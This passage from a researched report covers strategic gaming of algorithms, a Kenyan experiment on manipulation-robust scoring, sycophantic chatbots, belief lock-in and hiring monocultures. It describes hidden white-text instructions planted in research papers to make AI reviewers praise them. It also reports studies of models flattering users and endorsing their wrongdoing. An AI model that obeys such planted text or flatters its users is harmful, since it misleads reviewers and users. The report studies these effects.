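The burden is heavier for people who find it harder to adapt. If a second group of candidates pays 3 per point instead of 2, its social burden at a mark of 75 is 4.5, and its qualified candidates at 70 and 71 give up because passing would cost them more than 10. A lower mark would let them in, but also unqualified candidates from the first group. Groups can also start with different scores. In the American credit data that Liu and colleagues used, Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Milli and colleagues show that a lender that raises its cut-off to guard against gaming widens the gap in burden between these two groups, although they assume the cost of raising a score by one point.

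With many features instead of one exam score, even finding the most accurate rule can be hard. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases like the books, where going from 50 to 100 costs the price of 50 more. They prove that, for arbitrary costs, getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case.

### Gaming or real improvement

If coaching instead teaches the subject, raising the mark from 70 to 75 would be a mistake. With a mark of 70, the five candidates between 65 and 69 would study until they were qualified, and all 15 people who passed would deserve to. Raising it would lead those five to give up and stay unqualified.

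Gaming changes the decision but not the outcome the institution cares about, while improvement changes both. Which one happens depends on whether the feature people change causes the outcome. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) contrasts studying more, which makes a student better prepared for college, with switching schools to get a better class rank, which doesn't. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) argues that any method that successfully encourages improvement must work out, at least implicitly, which features cause the outcome.

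Old records can't show whether having books at home causes success or only predicts it. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) proposes using people's adaptation to a model to discover which features affect the outcome. For example, a college could offer free coaching to a random half of its new students and then test everyone again. If the coached students score five points higher than the others but do no better in their courses, the coaching improved only their test-taking.

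The word "gaming" also implies wrongdoing, which the causal definition doesn't. A poor candidate who pays to learn exam tricks because richer candidates all know them is gaming the exam under that definition, but it's hard to say they have done anything wrong.

### A field test in Kenya

Digital lenders in Kenya score applicants by how they use their phones, and some people try to work out the scoring. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) describe a con man who studied one digital lender for months with 30 SIM cards, took $30,000 in a day and vanished. They also report what they believe is the first field test of a rule designed to withstand such manipulation. Because financial regulations prevented them from making loans, they built an app that recorded how 1,557 people in Nairobi used their phones and paid them according to what it predicted about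 them.

The experiment had three parts:

1. In some weeks, participants got a flat payment and used their phones as usual. The researchers learned which habits went with a high income, for example.
2. In other weeks, the app offered randomly chosen payments for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The responses showed how costly each behaviour was to change. The number of texts sent responded 49 times as strongly as the number of people called during working hours.
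3. Finally, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to people it classified as high earners, or as having some other characteristic. The researchers randomly assigned either a standard rule or a robust one, and either hid the rule or disclosed it.

The disclosed rules were simple. One example in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) sets the payment at 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made.

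To build the robust rule, the researchers assumed that each further change in a behaviour costs a person more than the last. If a rule pays b per unit of change and the cost of each unit is c more than the one before, a person does best to change the behaviour by b/c units. The standard income rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, and the estimated c for texts was 0.035, so we would expect people to send about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents, which implies about 3 fewer. Calls were harder to change, so the robust rule kept most of the weight that the standard rule gave them.

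If everyone sent 11 fewer texts, the researchers could correct for it, as the exam board did by adding five points to the pass mark. But a person at the 90th percentile of adaptability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. After people adapt, the number of texts partly measures how good they are at adapting, so it predicts income less accurately.

This table gives the typical error in the weekly payment, for all the predicted characteristics together:

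| Rule | Hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule's error was only 9.3% higher than that of the hidden standard rule. The difference between the two disclosed rules is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021), but the difference for income alone could easily be (p = 0.495).

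The researchers predicted the robust rule's error well, at $4.02, but their prediction for the standard rule, $7.78, was far too high. Their model was therefore more useful for choosing between rules than for estimating the damage from gaming.

This evidence is encouraging, but the test was easy in some ways. Each rule used at most three behaviours, and participants could win only a few dollars. Phone use also explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so neither rule identified high earners very well. People who badly need a loan might try harder and find tricks that nobody in the experiment thought of.

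### Text written for AI readers

Language models make adaptation much easier when the feature being assessed is a piece of writing. Suppose exam candidates will spend up to 10 units of effort on raising their scores. If each point takes 2 units, they can gain five points. If a language model cuts that to 0.1 units, they can gain 100, and no pass mark would separate the qualified from the rest.

Employers could also learn something about applicants from the effort a well-fitted cover letter used to take. Björkegren and colleagues show in a simulation that manipulation can make a decision rule more accurate if the people an institution wants to select find the rule easiest to manipulate. Cover letters on Freelancer.com seem to have worked this way until anyone could generate a well-fitted one by pressing a button. Employers can't fix this by demanding better letters, since applicants can generate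 those too.

When a model also reads the applications, it may favour applications written with it, as it did in Xu and colleagues' simulations. This is a social burden in Milli and colleagues' sense, because a qualified person has to find out which model the employer uses and rewrite a good résumé with it. Rewriting takes little effort, but not everyone will know that it helps. An employer could reduce the advantage by having the model score a list of verified facts instead of the prose, but would lose whatever the prose revealed.

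Some writers give the model instructions directly. In *"Positive review only"* (2025), the news outlet Nikkei Asia reported finding instructions to AI reviewers, hidden in white or tiny type, in 17 research papers from 14 institutions. The instructions were to praise the paper or not to mention its faults. One co-author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who hand their work to an AI. The trick takes one line of text, which can be added to a paper of any quality. A content check on the resulting review would probably find nothing wrong. Journals can remove hidden text before a model reads the paper, but this doesn't address visible phrasing that happens to make the model's review more favorable.

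Websites have a similar incentive. Companies already spend many millions of dollars a year to rank higher in ordinary search engines. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) found in *GEO* that adding citations, quotations and statistics could make a web page up to 40% more visible in AI-generated search answers. Whether this is gaming depends on whether the additions also help the reader, as a relevant, accurate statistic would.

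### What each defence costs

**Secrecy** worked fairly well in Kenya over a few weeks. When participants knew only what the app was trying to predict, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against what the rule rewarded, though most were too small to distinguish from chance. When they saw the rule, 75% went in the rewarded direction. But rules leak, and outsiders can work them out from the decisions, as the man with the SIM cards did. A secret rule can therefore seem to work well until it suddenly fails. Secrecy also favours people with inside knowledge and keeps honest applicants from learning what they could improve. European Union data protection law requires institutions to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions.

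**Avoiding gameable features** can leave a model with less information. A phone's average battery level was one of the best predictors in the Kenyan data and also one of the easiest to change. In simulations, Björkegren and colleagues found that dropping the most gameable features sometimes left too little to predict with, and that giving them less weight worked better. Retraining after people have adapted, the usual alternative, nearly matched the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse.

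Features that are hard to fake can also be expensive for honest people. Milli and colleagues mention standardised tests, which can cost university applicants hundreds of dollars, and suggest dropping them where they barely improve admissions.

To choose the weights, an institution has to know how hard each feature is for people to change. Few can run an experiment as large as the Kenyan one to find out, but a survey is cheap enough to be worth trying first. The researchers asked 171 people to guess how hard each feature was to change, and the guesses matched the experiment's measurements poorly, with a correlation of 0.30. Even so, by the figures in Björkegren and colleagues' appendix, a rule based on the guesses would achieve about four-fifths of the robust rule's predicted improvement for income, though none of it for intelligence.

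**Changing the incentives** can remove the reason to game. Candidates in the exam example buy coaching because a single point can be worth 10. Suppose the benefit instead rises by 1 per point, from nothing at 65 to the full 10 at 75. Coaching still costs 2 per point, which is more than a point is now worth, so nobody buys it. Qualified candidates lose 1.5 on average because those between 70 and 74 no longer get the full benefit, but that is half the burden of a pass mark of 75. The institution also gives partial benefits, worth 10 in total, to four unqualified candidates. This could suit a lender, which can vary the size of a loan, but not a college, which has to either admit or reject each applicant.

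Whichever defence an institution chooses, it can test the rule before release by paying some people to try to beat it. In the Kenyan study, researchers held focus groups to find the most effective ways to change each behaviour, then told participants about them. If the institution also tracks the people who succeed, it can learn whether they gamed the rule or actually improved.

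## Checking what repeated use does to users' beliefs, preferences and skills

Gaming a model is deliberate, but repeated use can change users' beliefs, preferences and skills without their noticing. Experiments on these changes have lasted from about five minutes to seven weeks, so claims about effects over decades rest mostly on theory.

### How a small bias grows

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether people pick up a bias from a model. Fifty people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

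The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the faces don't predict the answer, a model makes the fewest mistakes by always giving the more common answer. To check this, the researchers trained the network on random answers, 53% of them "more sad", and it labelled every set "more sad". When they trained it on correct answers with the same small bias added, the bias stayed at three percentage points.

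Next, 50 new people judged 300 sets alongside the biased network. For each set, they answered first, then saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their initial answers were "more sad" 51% of the time in the first block of trials and 61% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer to the same set, so they had learned its bias and weren't just copying.

This drift did not appear when other people took the network's place. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the network but only 11% of disagreements with another person. The label also had an effect, because participants' bias did grow when they were told that human answers came from a computer, though less than with the real network.

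A straight line through the first and last blocks is a poor long-run forecast, because it would have people calling every set sad after another 18 blocks, while someone who copied the network perfectly would call only 65% of them sad. The experiment also didn't test a full feedback loop, because nobody retrained the network on the second group's answers.

An accurate model can improve people's judgement in the same way. In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading to the right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15 percentage points to 13.5. An algorithm that guessed 25 points too high pushed their estimates up by about two points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large relative to where people started. So asking users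 whether a model has influenced them is a poor test of its influence.

### Models that agree with their users

Language models often agree with people or flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. Training models to win users' approval encourages it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that eleven models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When Reddit readers had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

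A chatbot's agreement can mislead even a careful reasoner. Suppose a user has seen the numbers 2-4-6 and thinks the hidden rule is equally likely to be "even numbers" or "even numbers that go up by two", and that one in ten sets of three even numbers goes up by two. The user mentions the second rule to a chatbot, which offers 8-10-12 as another example. If the user assumes the chatbot chose at random from the sets that fit the hidden rule, this example is ten times as likely under the second rule, so the user's confidence in that rule rises from 50% to 91%. Another such example raises it to 99%. But the chatbot chose both examples to fit the user's guess, so they are no evidence that the guess is right.

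Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove that the average belief across many users of a sycophantic AI doesn't change, although individuals become more confident in their first guess. They then had 557 people play the number game, in which the true rule was "even numbers". Of the participants who saw random examples, 29.5% found the rule, compared with only 5.9% of those who used an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot. The ordinary chatbot also inflated people's confidence about as much as a chatbot told to confirm their guesses. Every group had a chatbot, so we can't tell whether people would have done better alone.

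Cheng and colleagues studied more personal beliefs. In one of their three experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Those whose chatbot endorsed their actions felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where 1,605 people read about imaginary quarrels. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in the reply but did not weaken its effect.

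There is a similar pattern in politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. According to Batista and Griffiths' summary, brief conversations with agreeable models made people hold more extreme views, feel more certain of them and rate themselves more highly.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal problems over three weeks. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the flattering one had no detectable effect on people's intellectual humility or on how they rated themselves against the average person.

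One reason may be that Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of their effect could come from criticism making people humbler. The outcomes also differ. Someone can be wrongly sure about one quarrel without becoming less humble in general. For now, there is good evidence that flattery changes people's judgement of the matter under discussion, but much weaker evidence that it changes their character.

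### Can a whole population lock in a false belief?

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, make a claim about the long run. They argue that users and language models can repeat each other's beliefs until a population is permanently sure of something false. In their mathematical model, one language model and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. Each round works like this:

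1. Everyone, including the language model, takes a new measurement with some random error.
2. The language model combines its measurements with the users' latest beliefs. It gives each belief λ₁ (lambda one) times the confidence the user reports.
3. Each user combines their own measurements with the language model's latest belief, at λ₂ times its reported confidence.

Users' beliefs get double-counted because they go into the language model's answers, which users then treat as independent evidence. If every user starts with one unit of confidence, the model receives (N − 1)λ₁ units and each user gets back (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group reaches the truth if this product is 1 or less, and almost certainly never does if it is greater than 1.

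With 101 participants, there are 100 users, so the threshold is a trust of 0.1 in each direction:

| Trust in each direction | Confidence returned for each unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | The group reaches the truth |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | It reaches the truth but is overconfident |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | It locks in a false belief |
| 0.20 | 4.00 | It locks in a false belief sooner |

Above the threshold, old confidence grows faster than new evidence arrives. At a trust of 0.11, old confidence grows by about 10% a round, so a measurement made 50 rounds after the start has less than 1% of the weight of one made at the start.

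This is less alarming than it sounds, because "false" here only means not exactly right. If all the measurements are equally noisy, the equations imply that at a trust of only 0.11 the final belief typically misses the truth by about 3% of the error in a single measurement, because the belief still averages many early measurements. Lock-in would do more damage if the early evidence were much worse than later evidence, as it might be with a new disease.

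The threshold also depends on how trust changes with population size. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a large group less. If the language model in effect averages its users' beliefs, so that λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), the product is λ₂. Lock-in then requires users to trust the language model more than themselves, however many users there are.

The most doubtful assumption is that users never allow for the language model repeating their own views back to them. They may trust it less than themselves, but they discount its answers by the same amount every time, without considering how much of each answer came from them. If users reported only what they had found out for themselves, confidence would stop compounding. Real people also check facts elsewhere, so the assumption is too strong as a description of everyone. But it isn't absurd, because participants in Cheng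 and colleagues' experiments often called flattering chatbots "objective" or "fair" and did not seem to recognise that their own views were being repeated.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process in ordinary language. They had 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play people with opinions on four controversial topics. Another copy played an expert who read and summarised all the opinions. On every topic, opinions converged near one end of the scale, and the result held across eight runs. However, copies of one model may agree more readily than people do, and the simulation gave them no new facts that could have changed their opinions.

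Evidence from real users is mixed. One study examined 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year and measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were. On moral, political and religious subjects, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. After each of the three version changes the researchers could study, the trend turned downward on their main measure, though not on all the others. When they followed the most active users individually, variety fell on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

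The drops in variety are also far from proof of lock-in, where people's beliefs become permanent. People may have started using the chatbot for different tasks, and Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain what caused the drops. Their results are still a reason for AI companies to run randomised tests on their own users.

### What feeds do to preferences

A recommender can change what people seek out as well as what they believe. The best evidence comes from randomised experiments on social media feeds. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports an experiment that gave about 5,000 American users of X either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased people's use of X and made some of their opinions more conservative, for example on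 the war in Ukraine. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Neither switch measurably affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. An evaluator who tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off might therefore have concluded that it had never influenced anyone.

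Other experiments found small effects or none. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign, and reported the results in *Science* in 2025. Showing people more or fewer posts with hostile or antidemocratic content changed their feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues tested slanted recommendations on an imitation of YouTube in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, and found little effect on political views.

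A short experiment that finds no effect can't rule out a slow one. When an experiment does find an effect, such as a shift of two points in ten days, we can't assume it will keep growing at that rate to 73 points in a year, because people may get used to a new feed or stop reading it.

### Why satisfaction is a poor test

Companies often judge such systems by asking users whether they are satisfied. This works badly if the system changes what satisfies them. For example, a viewer might come to enjoy whichever videos a feed shows for a month. After a month of documentaries, the viewer would rate documentaries 8 out of 10 and political quarrels 4, but a month of quarrels would reverse those ratings. Either feed would get an 8 after a month, so the survey can't show which was better for the viewer. The stable lending model had the same problem, because it looked best on data it had helped to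 create.

Satisfaction ratings can mislead even before users' preferences have changed. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed their opinions with several versions of a chatbot. They rated a version designed to be objective 0.64 points lower for satisfaction than the ordinary one on a five-point scale, and 0.52 points lower for trust. Letting users try the alternatives doesn't solve this. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those people were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice, but they more often said it understood them best.

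The three-week experiment suggests that flattery may also change what people expect from each other. Participants with the neutral chatbot felt better understood by people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale. For participants with the flattering chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 points compared with 5.70). If we picked one person from each group at random, the one with the flattering chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

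They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and their general mood was no different. They became more inclined to ask the chatbot for advice instead of friends and family, by 0.37 points relative to the neutral group. This shift appeared early and persisted through the three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is an open question whether such effects would grow or level off over months or years. Unlike many current products, the chatbots in the experiment kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the results may understate the effects of a chatbot with memory.

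To judge whether a system serves its users, an evaluator needs a standard that the system hasn't shaped. The evaluator can ask people what they hope to get from the system before they start using it, then check later whether they got it. The evaluator can also measure something other than users' approval, such as whether someone who had quarrelled with a friend made up with them.

### What a link with loneliness can't settle

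A survey comparing users with non-users is no substitute for the experiment. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital ran such a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

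AI companions might make people lonely, lonely people might turn to AI companions, or something else might cause both. In the same survey, family finances, safety at home and close relationships had the strongest links with how young people rated their lives, according to Век's *Что влияет на благополучие молодёжи* (2026), a Russian newspaper report.

People who use AI companions can be lonelier than people who don't, even if the companions have no effect. Suppose 1,000 young people live in insecure homes, where half use an AI companion and 40% are lonely. Another 1,000 live in secure homes, where 20% use one and 15% are lonely. Within each group, users and non-users are equally likely to be lonely. Overall, 230 of the 700 users are lonely (33%), compared with 320 of the 1,300 non-users (25%). The gap arises because users are more likely to live in insecure homes, so taking away their AI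 companions would not make any of them less lonely.

Comparing users and non-users from similar homes would remove the false link in this example. But it would not show whether loneliness or AI use came first, and a survey can't cover every difference between people. Gallup's researchers say they can't determine from their findings which explanation is right. Following the same people over time would help, and giving an AI companion to a randomly chosen half of those who want one would be better still.

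### Skills after the help is gone

People who use a tool for part of a job may get worse at doing that part without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI tool. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. If the tool caused the whole difference, doctors working without it were missing adenomas they would previously have found in about one patient in 17.

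The study was observational and doctors weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so something else could have changed between the two periods. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been busier. Even with the tool, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Either doctors had lost so much skill that the tool couldn't make up for it, or the patients or working conditions had changed. The second explanation seems at least as likely to account for part of the fall.

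The study is a good reason to look for lost skills, but a hospital can't use it to predict how large the loss will be. A hospital could get a better estimate by giving doctors the tool in random order and comparing the unaided work of doctors who have it with that of doctors still waiting for it. It would have to continue the unaided sessions for years to find out whether skills keep declining, level off or recover with practice.

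The loss isn't inevitable. Glickman and Sharot's participants became better at judging dots on their own after working with an accurate algorithm. They had to answer before seeing the algorithm's answer, so every trial gave them practice and feedback. A doctor who waits for a mark on the screen may get neither. Hospitals could try something similar by having doctors examine recorded procedures alone before seeing the tool's findings.

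There is even less evidence about how AI use affects people's skill at making their own decisions. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) distinguishes asking a language model for information from acting on its advice with little checking or thought. It reports that most studies measure people's intentions or what they say they do, and that research on how repeated delegation affects independent judgement is "almost entirely absent". A company could start to collect this evidence by occasionally giving some staff a task without the tool and comparing their decisions with those they made before the company adopted it.

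## Adding up the effects when many people and firms use similar models

A company that tests a model on its own staff and applicants can't see what happens when its competitors use the same model. Many uses of similar models can add up to harm even if each use is harmless or helpful.

### One mistake, ten rejections

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of good candidates. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good candidate is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same model, the chance is one in five. An audit of any single employer would find the same 20% error rate in both cases. Researchers call it a monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model or similar ones.

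Buying from different vendors doesn't help much if their models share a flaw. Suppose every model is biased against gaps in a work history, and this bias causes half of each employer's mistakes, always affecting the same 10% of good candidates. About one good candidate in ten is then still rejected by all ten employers.

The best field evidence comes from pymetrics, a company that scored job applicants on how they played online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied its decisions on 4 million applications to 156 employers. On average, its models rejected 42% of applications for a position, usually before any human had considered them. Among people who applied for four positions, the models rejected 10% every time, whereas independent decisions at the average rate would have rejected about 3% every time. Among people who applied for ten positions,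 the models rejected 4% every time, compared with about one in 6,000 under independent decisions. The paper's own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, also underestimated the share of people rejected every time, whatever the number of applications.

Human recruiters might also reject the same people repeatedly, because a weak candidate is likely to fail everywhere. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies, some of which probably used algorithms from various vendors. The rejections looked independent, but the experimenters had made the applicants about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in ability that would lead separate recruiters to the same decision. A fairer test would have several human recruiters assess the same real applicants without conferring.

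Applying more widely would reduce an applicant's risk of being rejected everywhere. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, even the least successful person got 52 recommendations. In a more realistic simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring that risk below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Adding results together can also hide harm. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended Black applicants 90% as often as white ones, which passes the four-fifths rule that American regulators use to spot possible discrimination. But about 11% of individual positions failed the rule for Black applicants, who sent 26% of their applications to those positions.

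### Whether a monoculture leaves more people without work

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that when an employer rejects a candidate, the job is still open to others. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people end up without work whether or not the employers share a model.

They also doubt that a shared model would keep the same people out year after year. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each firm hires its first choice, so B gets no job. If both rankings reverse the next year, B still gets no job. If the firms shared one ranking, whoever came last would miss out, and that person could change from year to year.

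This is a good reply to the claim that a monoculture must raise unemployment. It is weaker for loans, because a bank can refuse an applicant without lending to anyone else instead. It also does little to address the harm to someone whom a shared model misjudges for a lasting reason. Hedden and Raghavan mention Kyle Behm, who was rejected by firm after firm that used the same hiring algorithm, apparently because it picked up on a mental health condition. However, investigators may find such a bias more easily in one shared model than in dozens of separate ones.

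### How a more accurate model can lead to worse hiring

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to another objection, that a shared model wastes information. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that a shared model can lower the overall quality of hiring even if it is more accurate than each firm's recruiters. In their main setup, two firms each hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiters or a model available to both. The firms then choose in random order, each taking the highest remaining candidate on its list.

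Here is a simplified example. One candidate is outstanding and all the others are equally good. Each firm's recruiters independently put the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, and the model does so 80% of the time. A ranking that misses this person puts them too low for either firm to hire them from it. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate:

| | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the model |
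|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the model | 56% | 40% |

A firm does better with the model whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate then falls from 42% to 40%. The chance that either firm hires the candidate falls from 84% to 80%, because the firms now share one attempt with an 80% chance of success instead of making two independent attempts with a 60% chance each.

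The general proof starts from the model accuracy at which a firm does equally well with either method, given that its rival uses the model. In this example that accuracy is 75%, and the firm's chance is 37.5% either way. But a firm using its own recruiters does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, so both firms would gain if both gave up the model. This remains true when the model is slightly more accurate, even though each firm then strictly prefers to use it. In the example, the harm disappears once the model's accuracy passes 84%.

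Most of the losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are small. In one example with three candidates, the firms' total benefit is about 4% lower with the shared model. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's benefit falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. But Kleinberg and Raghavan can also construct cases with severe losses. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in a different hiring model. The theorem is therefore a reason to check for this kind of loss, but not to assume that it is large.

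### How often language models make the same mistake

Employers could try to keep their decisions somewhat independent by choosing different language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

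They then simulated hiring with real résumés. When 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' decisions about each applicant had been independent, the figure would be 0.3%. But when the simulation also filled a fixed number of jobs, successful applicants got jobs they liked better if all firms used one model, because the favourites received several offers and could choose. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a person only about twice as likely to get a job, compared with seven times under random rankings. A monoculture could therefore help people who can't apply everywhere. Firms did best with the newest models, whose greater accuracy outweighed their more similar errors.

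Shared errors also weaken the common practice of asking several models and taking a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence followed from another. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on the average correlation between its members' errors:

effective votes = number of models / (1 + (number of models − 1) × correlation)

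The correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Kohli estimates that human panels are worth 4 to 5.8 votes, but this estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable and takes their own majority view as the right answer. Human panels are plausibly worth more votes than the models, but how many more is uncertain.

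Even pairwise correlations can fail to show whether every model fails at once. Suppose three models answer four questions. In one pattern, each model alone misses a different one of the first three questions, and all three miss the fourth. In another, each pair of models misses a different one of the first three questions, and all three answer the fourth correctly. In both patterns, each model makes two mistakes and each pair has one mistake in common, so the pairwise correlations are the same, but only in the first do all three models miss the same question.

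Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all got the same 5.2% of mathematics questions wrong. Their pairwise correlations predicted joint failures on only 2.3%. The 5.2% represents just 17 questions, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

A majority vote among models can be wrong even when at least one of them answers correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

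People who check one chatbot's answer with another may be just as misled. United Nations University's *The Invisible Handshake* argues that the second model tends to build on the text it receives, so its agreement only looks like independent confirmation. The essay gives no data on this. A user can reduce the risk by asking the second model the original question without showing it the first answer, though both models may still make the same error.

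To find out whether models' forecasting errors are more alike than people's, researchers would have to score both on the same questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 questions, and contrasts it with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in another study. But an error here is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so two sensible forecasters who both say 70% will always have the same error. Spiro also looked for signs that ChatGPT had pulled human forecasts towards the models' and found none, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

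### Better stories that are more alike

Models can also reduce variety even when they make no mistakes. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with. But the stories were more similar to each other than stories people wrote without help.

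Lost variety matters most when a group is searching for something and needs only one member to find it. Suppose ten laboratories each test a different treatment, and each treatment has a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 65%. If an AI adviser finds a treatment with a 20% chance and all ten laboratories test that one instead, each laboratory's chance of success doubles, but the chance that any of them succeeds falls to 20%.

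Scientists may be exploring a narrower range of topics as they adopt AI. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed about 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. Most of the AI used was older machine learning, not chatbots. Scientists may also use AI mainly on topics that already have plenty of data.

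*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) lists similar findings for argumentative essays and brainstorming. In the brainstorming study, people's ideas converged even though each person felt more productive. Switching models may not restore variety, since Kim and colleagues cite research on creative tasks in which answers from different models were much more alike than answers from different people.

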